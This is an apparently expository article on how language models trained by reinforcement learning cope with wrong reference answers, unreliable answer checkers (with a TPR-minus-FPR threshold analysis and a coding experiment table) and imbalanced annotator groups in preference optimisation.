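Two studies from 2025 suggested that language models can learn from wrong labels with little loss of accuracy. Shao and colleagues trained a Qwen model only on incorrect answers and reported that its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, came within 5% of the score of the same model trained on correct answers. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, give the resulting accuracy on MATH-500 as 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without reversals.

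In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked 20 of the "incorrect" answers that Shao and colleagues had used and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the dataset listed only one. In other cases, the checking program had not recognised the listed answer when it was written in a different format. Zhu and Kang then used GPT-5 Pro to list the valid answers to every problem, and removed 16.4% of the data because the supposedly wrong answer was right.

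They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 wrong answers. Accuracy was lower than with correct answers, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on the AIME competition and 8.5 on the AMC competition. A reward given only for putting the final answer in a box worked about as well as training on the wrong answers, or better. The wrong answers had come from the same base model, so it reproduced them easily, and its average training reward was 149% higher than on correct answers.

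These results refute the claim that wrong answers are almost as good as right ones. But "destructive" is too strong a word for the effect at lower noise rates, since the average loss was 1.5 points with 10% wrong answers.

Zhu and Kang also tested five newer algorithms with half of the reference answers wrong. None beat plain GRPO by more than two points on every benchmark, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on clean data. One of the five was a forward correction that was given the true noise rates. It assumes that errors occur at random across responses, but a wrong reference answer affects every response to its question in the same way.

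Human errors did similar damage. Zhu and Kang hand-checked 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset that pairs plain-English questions with database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original examples than on the corrected ones. The forward correction did not consistently improve results here either.

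*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports more favourable results with the same kind of noise, in which the model's own most frequent wrong answer replaces the reference answer. With up to 30% wrong answers, most models scored nearly as well as they did with clean training data. Qwen models kept most of their gains in maths and science with up to 70% wrong answers. Llama models got worse when 50% or more of the answers were wrong, and so did Qwen models on graph problems, which are rare in pretraining data.

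Part of this conflict comes from the standard of comparison, because a model can improve a lot on its starting point and still end up several points below one trained on clean data. Some of the answers labelled as wrong may also have been right. If a sixth of them were, as in the data that Zhu and Kang checked, a nominal noise rate of 70% would mean a true rate of about 59%. The true rate is probably higher than 59%, because Rahman and colleagues kept only questions that the model sometimes answered correctly, which would have excluded many questions with faulty reference answers.

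The Llama models resemble an image network that memorises its labels. On maths, their training rewards rose almost equally fast whatever the share of wrong labels. Their reasoning often did not support their answers, even when these were correct. Further pretraining on 52 billion tokens of maths text, followed by training on worked solutions, allowed a Llama model to improve even when 70% of the labels were wrong. Neither step alone produced the full gain.

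### A threshold for the checker

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ask how unreliable a checker can be before training stops working. Let TPR be the share of correct responses that it accepts and FPR the share of wrong responses that it accepts. The threshold depends on the difference:

$$J = \text{TPR}-\text{FPR}$$

If $p$ is now the probability of a wrong response, the average reward is $q = \text{TPR}(1-p)+\text{FPR}\,p$ and its standard deviation is $\sigma_r=\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, so the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong responses is $J/\sigma_r$. In the simplest case, with one type of correct response and one type of wrong response, this leads to

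$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma_r}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If $J$ is positive, wrong responses die out. If it is zero, nothing changes on average, and if it is negative, wrong responses take over. Noise that leaves $J$ above zero should slow learning without changing where it ends.

Rad and colleagues tested this on a three-billion-parameter Qwen model that wrote Python programs. They changed verdicts on the programs at random, independently for each program, and measured the model's accuracy on new problems after two epochs. Its accuracy before training was 12.8%.

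| $J$ | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The direction changes at the point the theory predicts. At $J = 0.3$, accepting wrong programs does more harm than rejecting correct ones. Rad and colleagues connect this to the theory's predictions for late training, but those predictions imply the opposite, because errors should eventually disappear faster if the checker never rejects a correct program.

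The start of training, when 87% of programs are wrong, offers a better explanation. The formula then gives 23% of the clean learning speed if the checker only errs by accepting wrong programs, and 52% if it only errs by rejecting correct ones. But it also gives 52% for $J = 0.7$, where the final gain was almost twice as large, so it explains the order of the two results better than the size of the gains.

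The threshold also fits the experiments of Lv and colleagues, in which the model learned well with 40% of the rewards reversed ($J = 0.2$) and learned nothing with half reversed ($J = 0$). Llama-3.1-8B is an exception. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey, it collapsed with only 30% reversed ($J = 0.4$).

Wrong reference answers fit this analysis less well. When a question's reference answer is wrong, TPR is 0 and FPR is the share $f$ of wrong responses that contain that same answer, so $J = -f$. If all reference answers are wrong, accuracy should therefore fall. When Zhu and Kang used random numbers as reference answers, accuracy did fall, ending 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. When they used the model's own wrong answers instead, single-attempt accuracy ended slightly above that of the untrained model, although the model solved fewer problems when it had several attempts.

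A likely reason is that the theory describes the training questions, where the high rewards show that the model did learn the wrong answers. Each reward went to one specific mistake on one question, which may have little effect on new questions. In the programming experiment with $J = -0.1$, however, any wrong program could earn a reward, even gibberish, and a tendency to write gibberish carries over to new problems.

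The prediction that noise affects only the speed of learning also fails. With half of the reference answers wrong and $f = 30\%$, the average $J$ is about 0.35, so accuracy should eventually match that of clean training. Zhu and Kang saw no further improvement after three epochs, yet a gap of at least three points remained. Rad and colleagues show that the prediction no longer holds if training penalises departures from the starting model, in which case accuracy settles at a level that depends on $J$.

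Checkers for maths seem to be well above the threshold. In one test that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones ($J = 0.90$). A language model in the same role rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones ($J = 0.50$). These rates come from fixed sets of answers and can change during training. Even a good checker doesn't correct wrong reference answers. In the 58 studies that Gupta and Joshi survey, the only remedy for wrong reference answers is to verify them again.

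### Annotators as groups

Group imbalance in preference data is imbalance between sets of annotators, such as people from different countries. In 2024, Ramesh and colleagues proposed group-robust preference optimisation, which applies group DRO to the DPO loss, using these sets as the groups. It is a different method from the algorithm above, which is also abbreviated GRPO.

Suppose 80% of annotators prefer the shorter of two answers 90% of the time, and the rest prefer it 20% of the time. Plain DPO fits the overall rate of 76%, which gives an average loss of 0.39 for the majority and 1.20 for the minority. The group-robust solution is a probability of 50%, which gives both groups a loss of 0.69.

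That is the loss from giving each option a probability of one half, so protecting the minority has left the model unable to predict which option a user prefers. In Waterbirds, a model that recognised the bird's shape could do well on every group, but here the groups want different things. The model would need the user's group as an input, as in the case of the readers who disagreed about offensive sentences.

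Methods for detecting flipped labels can further disadvantage the minority. In this example, 24% of all labels favour the longer answer, and two thirds of those are honest judgements from the minority. A method that discounts labels that conflict with the model would reduce the influence of these minority annotators.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) proves a bound on welfare that holds for every group at once. The bound depends on a gap within each group, between the benefit if every member got their favourite response and the most benefit that one fixed mix of responses could achieve. The smaller this gap, the tighter the guarantee can be, even if other groups disagree among themselves. There is no gap if all members agree. If half want one response and half another, and each values only their favourite, the best mix achieves half of the possible benefit.

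Imbalance can also arise when a developer decides whose preferences to collect. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) shows that choosing annotators to maximise average benefit can leave some subgroups below an acceptable minimum benefit, even when the budget would allow every subgroup to reach it. Giving those subgroups more weight when choosing annotators can solve this.

If nobody has defined groups, a developer can treat each annotator as a group. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that applying CVaR to annotators gives an objective closely related to group DRO. Training then concentrates on the annotators whose preferences the model fits worst. These would probably include careless annotators, since no model can fit random choices.

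*TPO* (2026) also guards against shifts in prompts and preferences within each group, which group DRO does not address. These shifts can occur when people ask about new topics or change what they prefer.
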